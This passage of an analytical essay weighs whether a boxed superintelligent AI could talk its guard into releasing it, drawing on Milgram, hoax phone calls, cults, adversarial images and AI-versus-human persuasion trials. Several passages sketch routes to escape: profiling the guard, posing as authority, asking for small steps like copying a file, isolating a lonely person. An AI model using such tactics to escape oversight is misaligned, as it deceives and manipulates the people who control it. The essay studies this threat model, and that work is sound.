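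Interviews have worked better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys that predicted people's answers to a large social survey 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this kind of score divides the agent's accuracy by the share of answers people repeat two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a score of 86% means the agent gets about 69% right.

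Park's interviews lasted two hours, the same as a standard AI-box game. An AI that could persuade its guard to talk about his life might learn more about him in that time than from years of his posts.

Some twins try to predict how a person will respond to a message, which is closer to what a manipulator would need. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes a twin that predicts how a person will rate a new message from facts about them and up to seven of their earlier ratings. An AI could use such a twin to choose among drafts before the person saw any of them. But a person may rate a message "very good" and still not do what it asks. Twins can also miss what is particular to a person. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), richer profiles brought the meaning of a twin's writing closer to that of human writing but did not capture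 the individual's style.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so a superintelligence might do better by finding clues in the same posts that those models missed. It still could not recover what the writing does not contain, such as how the guard would react to a situation he has never been in or written about.

Even a very good model of someone does not give much control over them by itself. *Who are you?* proposes a test in which a machine competes with a person's own friends to imitate that person. A machine that won could still have little control over the person. Close friends and spouses can often predict what someone will say, yet many of them have tried for years to get that person to stop smoking, without success.

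### Half the pieces and an unwilling cat

The work that proposes the five-level scale uses a chess analogy to argue that intelligence cannot always make up for a lack of means. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. On this view, an AI that can only send text likewise lacks most of the means it could use to control a person.

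As the chess analogy suggests, a large enough handicap can outweigh any amount of skill, but nobody knows how large a handicap it is to be limited to text. Chess programs that specialise in playing without a queen already beat many good amateurs in fast games. Chess also has fixed rules and two players who want opposite things, whereas a guard may want some of what the AI offers. Because he has the keys, the AI could win by persuading him to help it, which no chess program can do with its opponent.

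The other analogy comes from the talk by Idle Words. Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants his cat to get into a carrier. He may understand cats very well, but he cannot make the cat go in if it does not want to. Einstein could at least grab the cat, but the talk suggests that it might still resist him fairly well. The talk also cites the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s and failed because the birds scattered.

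Hawking's cat shows that understanding an animal does not guarantee a way to move it. But a guard, unlike a cat, can follow an argument, believe a promise or fear a threat. Hawking could also have used a few words from his speech synthesiser to ask someone else to put the cat in the carrier, and an AI that can talk to people has the same option. The emu comparison is also weak, because the soldiers had to deal with thousands of birds and the AI may need only one guard.

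Patient owners get cats into carriers without force by leaving the carrier open for a few weeks, putting food inside and watching what the cat does. This is feedback steering, and it requires no model of the cat's neurons. It works because cats like food and get used to things. Training a cat to do something it had no reason to do would be much harder. AI Impacts suggests checking how far such methods go with people by looking at the most effective brainwashing humans have done to each other.

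## What people have made others do with words

A superintelligence should be able to do anything that people have done to each other by talking, provided it has the same means. In the most alarming human examples, the persuader usually had more than words, such as a laboratory, a badge, or control over when the other person ate and slept.

### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram paid people from around New Haven, Connecticut, to take part in what he told them was a study of memory. Each volunteer played a "teacher", who tested a "learner" strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer the teacher had to press the next of thirty switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 285 and later fell silent. When a teacher hesitated,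 an experimenter told him to go on, with phrases ranging from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter didn't offer a reward for obeying or threaten punishment for stopping.

Psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would go all the way to 450 volts. In the version Milgram describes in *The Perils of Obedience*, 25 of 40 people did.

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, with very different results. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the counts against the original handwritten records. The table gives some of these counts.

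| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, contact by telephone only | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 |
| Two other teachers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Teacher reads the questions, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

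Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 323 of 740 people obeyed, or 44%.

The telephone version is the closest to a text-only channel. In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reports that the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left and gave the rest by phone. Obedience fell from 65% to 22.5%. Several people who stayed on gave weaker shocks than they were supposed to, and some of them assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage. When he returned to the room, he could often get people who had refused by phone to continue. The recorded orders seem to have worked a little better than the telephone, but with only forty people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

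Embarrassment may explain much of this. Milgram thought people feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that sorts versions of his experiment by whether stopping meant an open clash with the experimenter. An average of 55% of people continued to the final shock in versions where it did, compared with only 11% in the others. An AI that can only type would be much less able to apply this pressure.

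### Replications and doubts

Ethics committees would not allow the full experiment today, so researchers use a shorter version, devised by the psychologist Jerry Burger, that ends at 150 volts. Burger found only slightly less obedience than Milgram had, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. When Grzyb and Dolinski ran a similar version in Poland, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. Among people who had first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But Grzyb and Dolinski had removed the learner's final plea to be released, to spare the volunteers stress, so their figures are weak evidence of how many people would have continued after hearing it.

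One of Milgram's findings has held up less well. In his experiment, 36 of 40 people refused after seeing two other teachers refuse. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, describes a partial replication in which people who saw one person refuse obeyed as often as those who saw nobody refuse. The results may differ because one dissenter is less persuasive than two.

A more serious doubt is whether Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting anyone. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than those who did not. Dolan (2019) reports in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that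 believers were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. However, the volunteers filled in the questionnaires afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to say he had never been fooled. Milgram's 65% probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request, but nobody can say by how much.

In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, David Kaposi, a psychologist who studied recordings of 140 sessions, describes what the experimenter said. The experimenter's most common prompt by far was "Please continue", and people nearly always did. When he argued with them instead, they tended to leave at once. He may have argued mainly with people who were about to leave anyway, so this doesn't prove that arguing backfired, but clever arguments seem unlikely to explain his success.

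The experimenter also lacked precise control over the people who obeyed. He got them to press the switches, but not to run the memory test properly. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study of 136 recordings, in which Kaposi and a colleague found that none of the fully obedient teachers had followed the whole procedure. They broke its rules in 48% of their shocks, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming.

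*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on historians' work suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced a high rate of obedience. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as evidence about human nature, but it makes them more relevant to the question of control, because a manipulator would also keep adjusting the situation until people complied.

### The strip-search calls

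Orders given by telephone often failed in Milgram's laboratory, but a caller with a better story has persuaded people to commit sexual abuse. On 9 April 2004 a man rang a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, from a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away. He told the assistant manager that he was a police officer and that a young employee had stolen money from a customer. On his instructions, the assistant manager strip-searched the employee. During the same call, he persuaded the assistant manager's boyfriend to sexually assault the employee. According to WHAS11, a Louisville television station, the caller rang dozens of restaurants in as many as 30 states over nine years.

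The exact numbers are uncertain. *McDonalds strip search scam*, a set of podcast notes, says that by April 2004 such calls had duped supervisors in at least 68 stores in 32 states, including at least 17 branches of McDonald's. QSRweb's *Trial set to begin in McDonald's strip-search hoax* (2007) reports that the caller had already struck 32 other branches. OK Whatever's *The Infamous Phone Scammer Who Tricked People Into Lewd Acts* cites the Louisville Courier Journal's count of about a dozen reported cases by the end of 2000 and 60 by the end of 2003. These sources are less reliable than court records, but they agree that there were dozens of victims.

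These counts leave out the managers who hung up, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. If the caller had to call 700 restaurants to find 70 that obeyed him, for example, nine out of ten managers resisted. He could also choose his targets, and OK Whatever says he favoured rural areas and workplaces with young, inexperienced staff.

The caller was not there in person and had no real power to punish anyone, so in one sense he used only words. But he invoked the authority of the police, and the manager already had authority over the employee. He also relied on nobody interrupting. In an earlier case, the search ended when another manager came into the office to fetch some keys.

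General warnings may not be enough against a caller like this, because a rule in a manual helps only if the person taking the call remembers it and sees that it applies. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, McDonald's says that it had told managers about such hoaxes before 2004 and that its manual forbade them to search anyone. The employee sued the company, alleging that it had failed to warn her and her colleagues.

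An AI could not use this trick on a guard who knew he was talking to an AI, but it could use it on someone who did not know, if it got access to a phone line or an email account. Typing would put it at some disadvantage, because a caller can hear hesitation and demand an immediate answer, while a person reading a message can stop and check.

### Hypnosis

Hypnosis seems to be a more direct way to control people. In experiments published in 1939 and 1952, the psychologists Rowland and Young got deeply hypnotised people to pick up a poisonous snake, take a penny out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid at an assistant. When asked while awake whether they would do such things, the same people had refused in horror.

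*Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) repeated Young's experiment with a control group of people who only pretended to be hypnotised. The pretenders did the same things, and so did people who were awake and not pretending, when the experimenter gave the instructions as if he expected them to comply. They trusted, correctly, that nobody running an experiment would let them come to serious harm.

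The experiment itself was therefore enough to produce the behaviour. People who have agreed to be subjects will do many things they would otherwise question. An acquaintance who is asked to do ten push-ups will usually ask "Why?", but one who has agreed to take part in an experiment is more likely to ask "Where?"

Given this result, Rowland's and Young's experiments are no longer evidence that hypnosis gave them any special power over people. Hypnosis might still have some power, since an experiment can detect little added effect when nearly everyone obeys without it. A fair test would need an act that people refuse when awake, and experimenters can't ethically let anyone carry out a truly dangerous one. *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (Orne, 1962) reviewed experiments and criminal cases and found the reports contradictory.

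Later work has kept to harmless acts. Bryant and Hung (2013), in *Oxytocin Enhances Social Persuasion during Hypnosis*, gave 28 highly hypnotisable people either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust. Those who received oxytocin were more likely to swear during the experiment and to dance on cue, but this effect needed a drug as well as words.

### The CIA's search for mind control

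During the Korean War, captured Americans made films confessing to germ warfare. *Society of the Psyop, Part 2* (Paglen, 2024) reports that more than half of the American prisoners had signed statements denouncing the war by the time it ended. American officials concluded that the other side had learned to brainwash people. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, compared the brain of such a prisoner to a phonograph playing a record someone else had chosen. Three days later he authorised a programme, MKULTRA, to find out how to brainwash people. Over the following years the CIA paid for at least 149 subprojects on LSD, hypnosis, sensory deprivation and many other topics, and some of the people it experimented on did not know they were subjects.

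A simpler explanation for the prisoners' statements is that their captors controlled their food, their medical care and their chances of getting home, and signing was an easy way to improve all three. The captors got many prisoners to sign but won over very few of them, since only 21 of several thousand American prisoners refused to go home when the war ended.

Paglen writes that the CIA did learn to program minds. The clearest success he describes is a subproject on steering animals by remote control, probably with electrodes in their brains. The subproject, which did not work through words, began with rats and donkeys and moved on to dogs. The CIA stopped funding it in 1962, and nobody knows whether anyone tried the method on people.

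MKULTRA produced no known method of making a particular person do a particular thing. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so we can't be quite certain that the program failed. But a reliable method would have been extremely useful for the rest of the Cold War, and no known operation depended on one. This is decent evidence that human researchers, even with money and few scruples, could not find a way to control minds in twenty years. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail, because it might notice things they missed.

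### What coercive groups add

Groups that demand total commitment talk to their members a lot, but they also change how those members live. They separate recruits from family and old friends, and keep them so busy that they are short of sleep and rarely alone. They also surround each recruit with believers, so a recruit who has doubts sees nobody else doubting.

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who went to introductory workshops of the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years.

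For the few who stay, the effects can be extreme. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, a settlement that the preacher Jim Jones had built in the jungle of Guyana. Many of the adults killed themselves on his orders, after years in his movement and several rehearsals. It was also a mass murder, because about a third of the dead were children and armed guards surrounded the adults. Jonestown shows that "words don't work that way" is too broad if the words come every day from someone who controls the rest of a person's life. It does not refute Caplan's claim about ten words, since Jones had years, a remote settlement and guns.

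An AI could imitate part of this through text. It could keep a lonely person company every evening and encourage him to distrust his friends. It could not lock him in or post a guard at the door, and he could still meet people who disagreed with it.

### Choosing the person and the act

None of these persuaders could pick any person and any act and expect to succeed. The hoax caller chose the act, but he could ring another restaurant if a manager hung up. Coercive groups keep the recruits who respond and lose the rest. Milgram's figures are more informative about a given individual, because he did not select people for weakness. About a third refused to go to 450 volts with the experimenter in the room, and more than three-quarters refused when he gave instructions by telephone.

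A guard ordered never to release an AI would also have to defy a legitimate authority to do so, whereas Milgram's volunteers and the restaurant managers thought they were obeying one. Their obedience is therefore a poor guide to how often such a guard would give in. The AI-box games are a closer comparison, despite their small numbers and secrecy.

Obedience in Milgram's experiments was highest when the volunteer had only a minor part and someone else pressed the switch. An AI might therefore have more success asking for something that hardly feels like a release, such as copying a file for a colleague to check. Several gatekeepers may find it easier to refuse if they can see each other refuse, but if each handles only one step, they may all go along because the final decision seems to belong to someone else.

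## Stimuli optimised to drive the brain

Human persuaders learn what works by trying things on people. A computer can do some of this much faster by searching through images, sentences or sequences of choices for one that produces a chosen response. Such optimised stimuli are the closest any laboratory has come to hacking a brain through the senses. If brains have the kind of exploitable flaws that Yudkowsky and Gwern lead us to expect, this research is a good place to look for them.

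### Seizures set off by light

The clearest case of a picture overriding people's control of their own bodies happened by accident in December 1997, when a Japanese television channel broadcast an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon*. In the episode, red and blue light alternated about twelve times a second for four to six seconds, depending on the account. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of the cases were first seizures. Most were tonic-clonic seizures, in which a person loses consciousness, stiffens and jerks.

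Known physics is enough to explain this. Flashing light can excite many neurons in the visual cortex together, and in a susceptible person the activity can grow into a seizure. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a figure of about 1 person in 4,000 with the condition. Somewhere between 0.3% and 8% of people show an abnormal brain response to flicker, though not all of them have epilepsy. A guard could therefore be susceptible without knowing it. This is unlikely, especially since susceptibility peaks between the ages of 7 and 19, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026).

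To prevent seizures, regulators have limited what broadcasters may show. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes guidelines that restrict flashes faster than three a second and flashes that fill more than a quarter of the screen. Seizures from television became less common in Japan after the rules came in.

A seizure takes control away from the viewer without giving it to anyone else. *Reflex Epilepsy* reports that about 10% of patients with television-induced seizures feel "drawn like a magnet" to the screen before the convulsion, which looks a little more like steering. But nobody has found a pattern of flashes that would draw them anywhere else.

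Plain text on a screen that the guard controls cannot flash at him, but it isn't entirely harmless. In a rare condition called reading epilepsy, reading sets off jerks of the jaw, which can develop into a full seizure if the person keeps reading.

### Pictures altered to mislead

A neural network that labels photographs gives each possible label a probability. Someone with a copy of the network can work out how each pixel affects those probabilities, then change every pixel slightly to make a wrong label more likely. The network may then label an elephant as a clock, while a person sees an elephant with some faint noise. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Adversarial examples made using one network often fool other networks that their makers had no access to, so they might also fool people.

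In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested on 38 people whether images altered to fool neural networks also fool humans. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and the person pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

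Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs with the same alteration added upside down. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. In another test, the researchers took a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, and altered it so that the networks classified it as a dog. People who had to answer "cat" or "dog" chose the intended answer more than half the time, which noise alone would not explain.

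The average effect was modest, and not everyone showed it. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the real alteration than with the upside-down one. People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much fainter alterations. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when both showed an omelette. In the best-controlled experiment, with 389 people, the researchers had used the networks to alter one version towards one category and the other towards a second. People's answers about the same pair changed with the category named in the question, so they were not simply picking the sharper picture.

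When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 256, people gave the intended answer 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used to design the pictures gave it 85.3% of the time. Stronger alterations biased people more, but people still rarely mislabelled a single altered picture when asked directly what it showed. The alterations influenced people mainly when the obvious content of the photograph could not answer the question.

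An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, cast doubt on reports that people and networks agree about such pictures. It found that the agreement depended on which pictures and answer options the experimenters chose, and fell to near chance once it controlled for these. Veerabadran and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem, but the criticism shows how easily a multiple-choice question can create an apparent effect.

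Much larger effects have since come from better models of human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained on adversarial examples until they resisted most of them. Fooling such a network requires changing features that its classifications depend on more heavily, and people's classifications turned out to depend on them too. Online volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same overall size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

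Both sides of the argument about mind control can use this result. Ordinary adversarial examples failed on people before 2023 because of the search method, not because people are robust to changes this small, and people may be making similar mistakes about language now. On the other hand, the altered pictures often contain recognisable features of the new animal, so a person who answers "frog" has some reason to. Elsayed and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial pictures optimised to fool more networks look more meaningful to people. If language works the same way, a message optimised to move people strongly might look much more like a good argument or a touching story than a secret code. It could still be dangerous, but it would work by persuasion or manipulation.

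### Driving chosen neurons in monkeys

Judgments about pictures are an indirect sign of what happens in the brain. Electrodes let researchers target particular neurons. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a neural network to create images that made chosen groups of neurons in the middle of a monkey's visual system respond unusually strongly. The images looked nothing like ordinary scenes.

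Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used ordinary photographs in a follow-up, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They implanted electrodes in three macaques, in the brain area that represents whole objects. On the first day they showed the monkeys more than 10,000 photographs and recorded the responses at typically about ten sites, each containing several neurons. Overnight they fitted a model to the recordings and used it to make nearly invisible changes to new photographs. On the second day they showed the monkeys the new photographs with and without the changes.

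One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to the original photographs, and 514 times a second on average after the alterations. On average, across the experiments and many targets, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the unintended change in other directions. The team also reproduced the MIT logo as a pattern of neural activity, one column at a time.

This is remarkable control of neurons, but it is little evidence about whether a monkey can be controlled, because the researchers did not test whether the animals perceived or did anything differently. They suggest that many patterns of activity in this area may accompany nearly the same experience, which would explain how a barely visible change can affect the neurons so strongly. The area has around ten million neurons, so a method that works on ten sites may not scale up to the whole area. Each photograph also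 needed its own alteration, because the model predicted that no single alteration would work on all of them. The method also needed the previous day's recordings from the same animal.

Researchers can also search without a model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a computer showed monkeys a batch of images, measured how fast a chosen neuron fired at each one, and used the scores to generate the next batch. This is feedback steering applied to a neuron. It works because the computer gets a new score every quarter of a second. An AI trying to persuade a guard to open its box would not get scores at that rate.

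A manipulator would probably care more about emotion than about vision. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes images that researchers created to activate models of the human amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions. An image that activates these models might not frighten a person, let alone make him act on the fear.

### Sentences that excite or quieten the language network

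For a text-only AI, sentences are a more relevant test than pictures. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which are a rough sign of neural activity, in the language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side of the brain. The researchers then fitted a formula that used the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model, to predict the language network's response to a sentence.

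They used this formula to search about 1.8 million existing sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. They tested these on people whose scans had not been used to build the formula.

| New people | Sentences chosen to excite | Sentences chosen to quieten |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, all kinds of sentence mixed together | 85.7% above ordinary sentences | 97.5% below |
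| Four people, each kind of sentence in its own block | 12.9% above | 56.6% below |

The effect went in the same direction in both groups, but its size differed so much that the headline figure of 85.7% deserves little weight on its own.

The sentences chosen to excite the network included "Turin loves me not, nor will", and those chosen to quieten it included "We were sitting on the couch". The network tended to respond more strongly to sentences that were surprising, ungrammatical or implausible, presumably because they took more work to understand. Nobody came away with a new belief or an urge to do something. Sentences that are hard to understand would seldom help someone talk a guard into a release.

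The researchers could choose sentences that would work on a new reader without measuring that reader's responses first, which supports the idea that an AI could learn from some people how to influence others. They also tried a more aggressive search, starting with a random sentence and changing it step by step to strengthen or weaken the predicted response. In two people, the sentences designed to strengthen the response raised it by 57%, but those designed to weaken it failed to lower it, and the sentences from this search often read like lists of words.

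Better models may improve on this. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (2026) reports that the internal activity of larger models matches brain activity more closely, and GPT2-XL is small by current standards. But the room for improvement is limited. Tuckute and colleagues' predictions for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.43 with the new readers' average responses. They estimated that even a perfect model would reach 0.62, because people differ and scanners are noisy.

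### Learning to steer people's choices

The most direct test of an algorithm's power over behaviour involves neither brain scans nor strange images. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steered people through simple tasks by controlling what happened to them. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected records of people doing a task normally, and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
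2. They trained a second network, the adversary, by letting it play against the first one many times. It received a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's choices as they happened, so the adversary could adapt to them.

The second step makes the method practical, because training an adversary takes far more attempts than any group of volunteers could provide, while a simulated person can play as often as necessary.

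| Task | People behind the model | New people | What the adversary achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, over and over | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to its target, against an expected 50% |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 trials, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | 232 | 209 | It earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

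In the first task, a choice sometimes earned a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary decided in advance which square would pay on each turn, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not favour its target square by giving it more rewards overall. It began by rewarding the target until people settled on it. It then assigned many of the other square's rewards to turns when people were unlikely to choose that square, so those rewards went unseen. If someone started choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

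In the second task, the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and did not see how anyone responded. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people were more likely to make mistakes. As a result, the volunteers made about two extra mistakes each.

The investment game looks most like a confidence trick. In each round a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to give the adversary, which received triple that amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to make as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings and tested it on 155 people. The gap in earnings was smaller than with the random partner, which shows that the same method can serve a benign aim.

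The method depends on having the right model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, instead of human data, drew only 58.1% of choices to its target when it played against the model of human players. But people's habits can be exploited without an elaborate model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a competition in which 3,521 people played the same game against various algorithms. One entry relied on people's liking for patterns, rewarding the target side in a regular sequence with growing gaps and pausing the sequence when someone chose the other side.

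### The distance to a chosen act

Dezfouli and colleagues modelled people with networks of no more than ten units, so a superintelligence could surely predict the volunteers better. That might not have helped much in the first task. Even when the adversary played against its own model of a person, whose internal state it could read exactly, the model chose the target square only 76.4% of the time. A cleverer adversary might have found a better strategy, but having to give each square 25 rewards would still have limited it.

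The volunteers also had no reason to prefer one square to the other. Moving someone from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.3. The same multiplication would raise a guard's chance of opening the box from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 430. Influence may not work this way, and a long conversation might combine many such effects. The calculation shows only that the same influence could have a large effect on people who don't care and a very small one on somebody determined to refuse.

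Text also gives an optimiser less to work with than pictures do. In the experiments in which people sorted pictures of animals, each picture had 150,528 numbers, and the computer could change all of them slightly while keeping the picture recognisable. A sentence has only a handful of words, and changing any of them is visible and usually alters the meaning. This makes it harder to hide an exploit in an innocent message, although an AI with months of conversation would have far more words to arrange.

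Another obstacle is that the AI would need a way to score each candidate message. The searches for sentences and for sequences of rewards relied on many measurements of how people had responded to similar ones. Researchers designed the altered photographs without such measurements, but they used networks trained on millions of labelled pictures to stand in for people. As with Caplan's ten words, an AI trying to get released for the first time has no record of earlier releases to learn from. It would have to optimise something it could measure, such as the guard's friendliness, which might not lead the guard to release it.

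A company with millions of users is in a much better position, because it can measure whether a change in a chatbot's wording makes people talk for longer or buy a subscription, and it can repeat the experiment every day. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak effect on each person may be reliable across a population. The methods in these studies are therefore best suited to influencing things many people do often and don't feel strongly about, such as staying in a conversation for another ten minutes.

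## AI against expert human persuaders

Debaters, canvassers and salespeople persuade people for a living, so they are a natural comparison for an AI. In recent trials, AI models and human experts tried to persuade strangers in short written conversations. The models were more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information in the time available.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each person to a human or one of several AI models, including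 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without revealing which. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a chance. They held a three-week tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The debaters they recruited had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let the debaters vote on which proposals to argue about. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

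| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

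The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points on average, while the best human, a debater, moved it by an estimated 9.9 points. The AI models were more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals. Their lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, perhaps because those people's opinions could shift further.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for a rematch. Over two four-hour sessions they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and looked up what the AI would have written at any point in their place. They went on to write longer messages with about 54% more factual claims. But their effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed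 by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The table gives 4.6 for the debaters because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its lead much more. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each reply, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points.

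This result may mean that the AI has no advantage except speed, or the experiment may have removed several advantages at once, since a 55-word reply leaves less room for facts, examples and explanation. The humans were also handicapped because they could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. A campaign that let its canvassers do both might narrow the gap.

### Giving away real money

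People may say they have changed their minds but be unwilling to act on it. In the fourth experiment, each person therefore received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

People gave 21.3 pence more than a control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous.

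Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a piece for the research group Forethought, that the stakes were tiny. The money was also a windfall, and giving away 21 pence of a pound one has just received is very different from handing over one's savings.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

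A Persuasive effect that fades before the election is nearly useless to a political campaign, but the guard of a boxed AI has to stay persuaded only long enough to let the AI out.

### The political trials of 2025

Two papers published in December 2025 had already shown that AI could change political opinions, but neither compared it with human experts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues in more than 91,000 conversations with people in the UK. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points in about nine minutes. Conversations had 41% to 52% more effect than a 200-word message on the same subject, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

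The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could shift agreement by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. That is a large effect for a short chat, but it would still leave many opponents unconvinced. People can also move along a scale of agreement without giving anything up.

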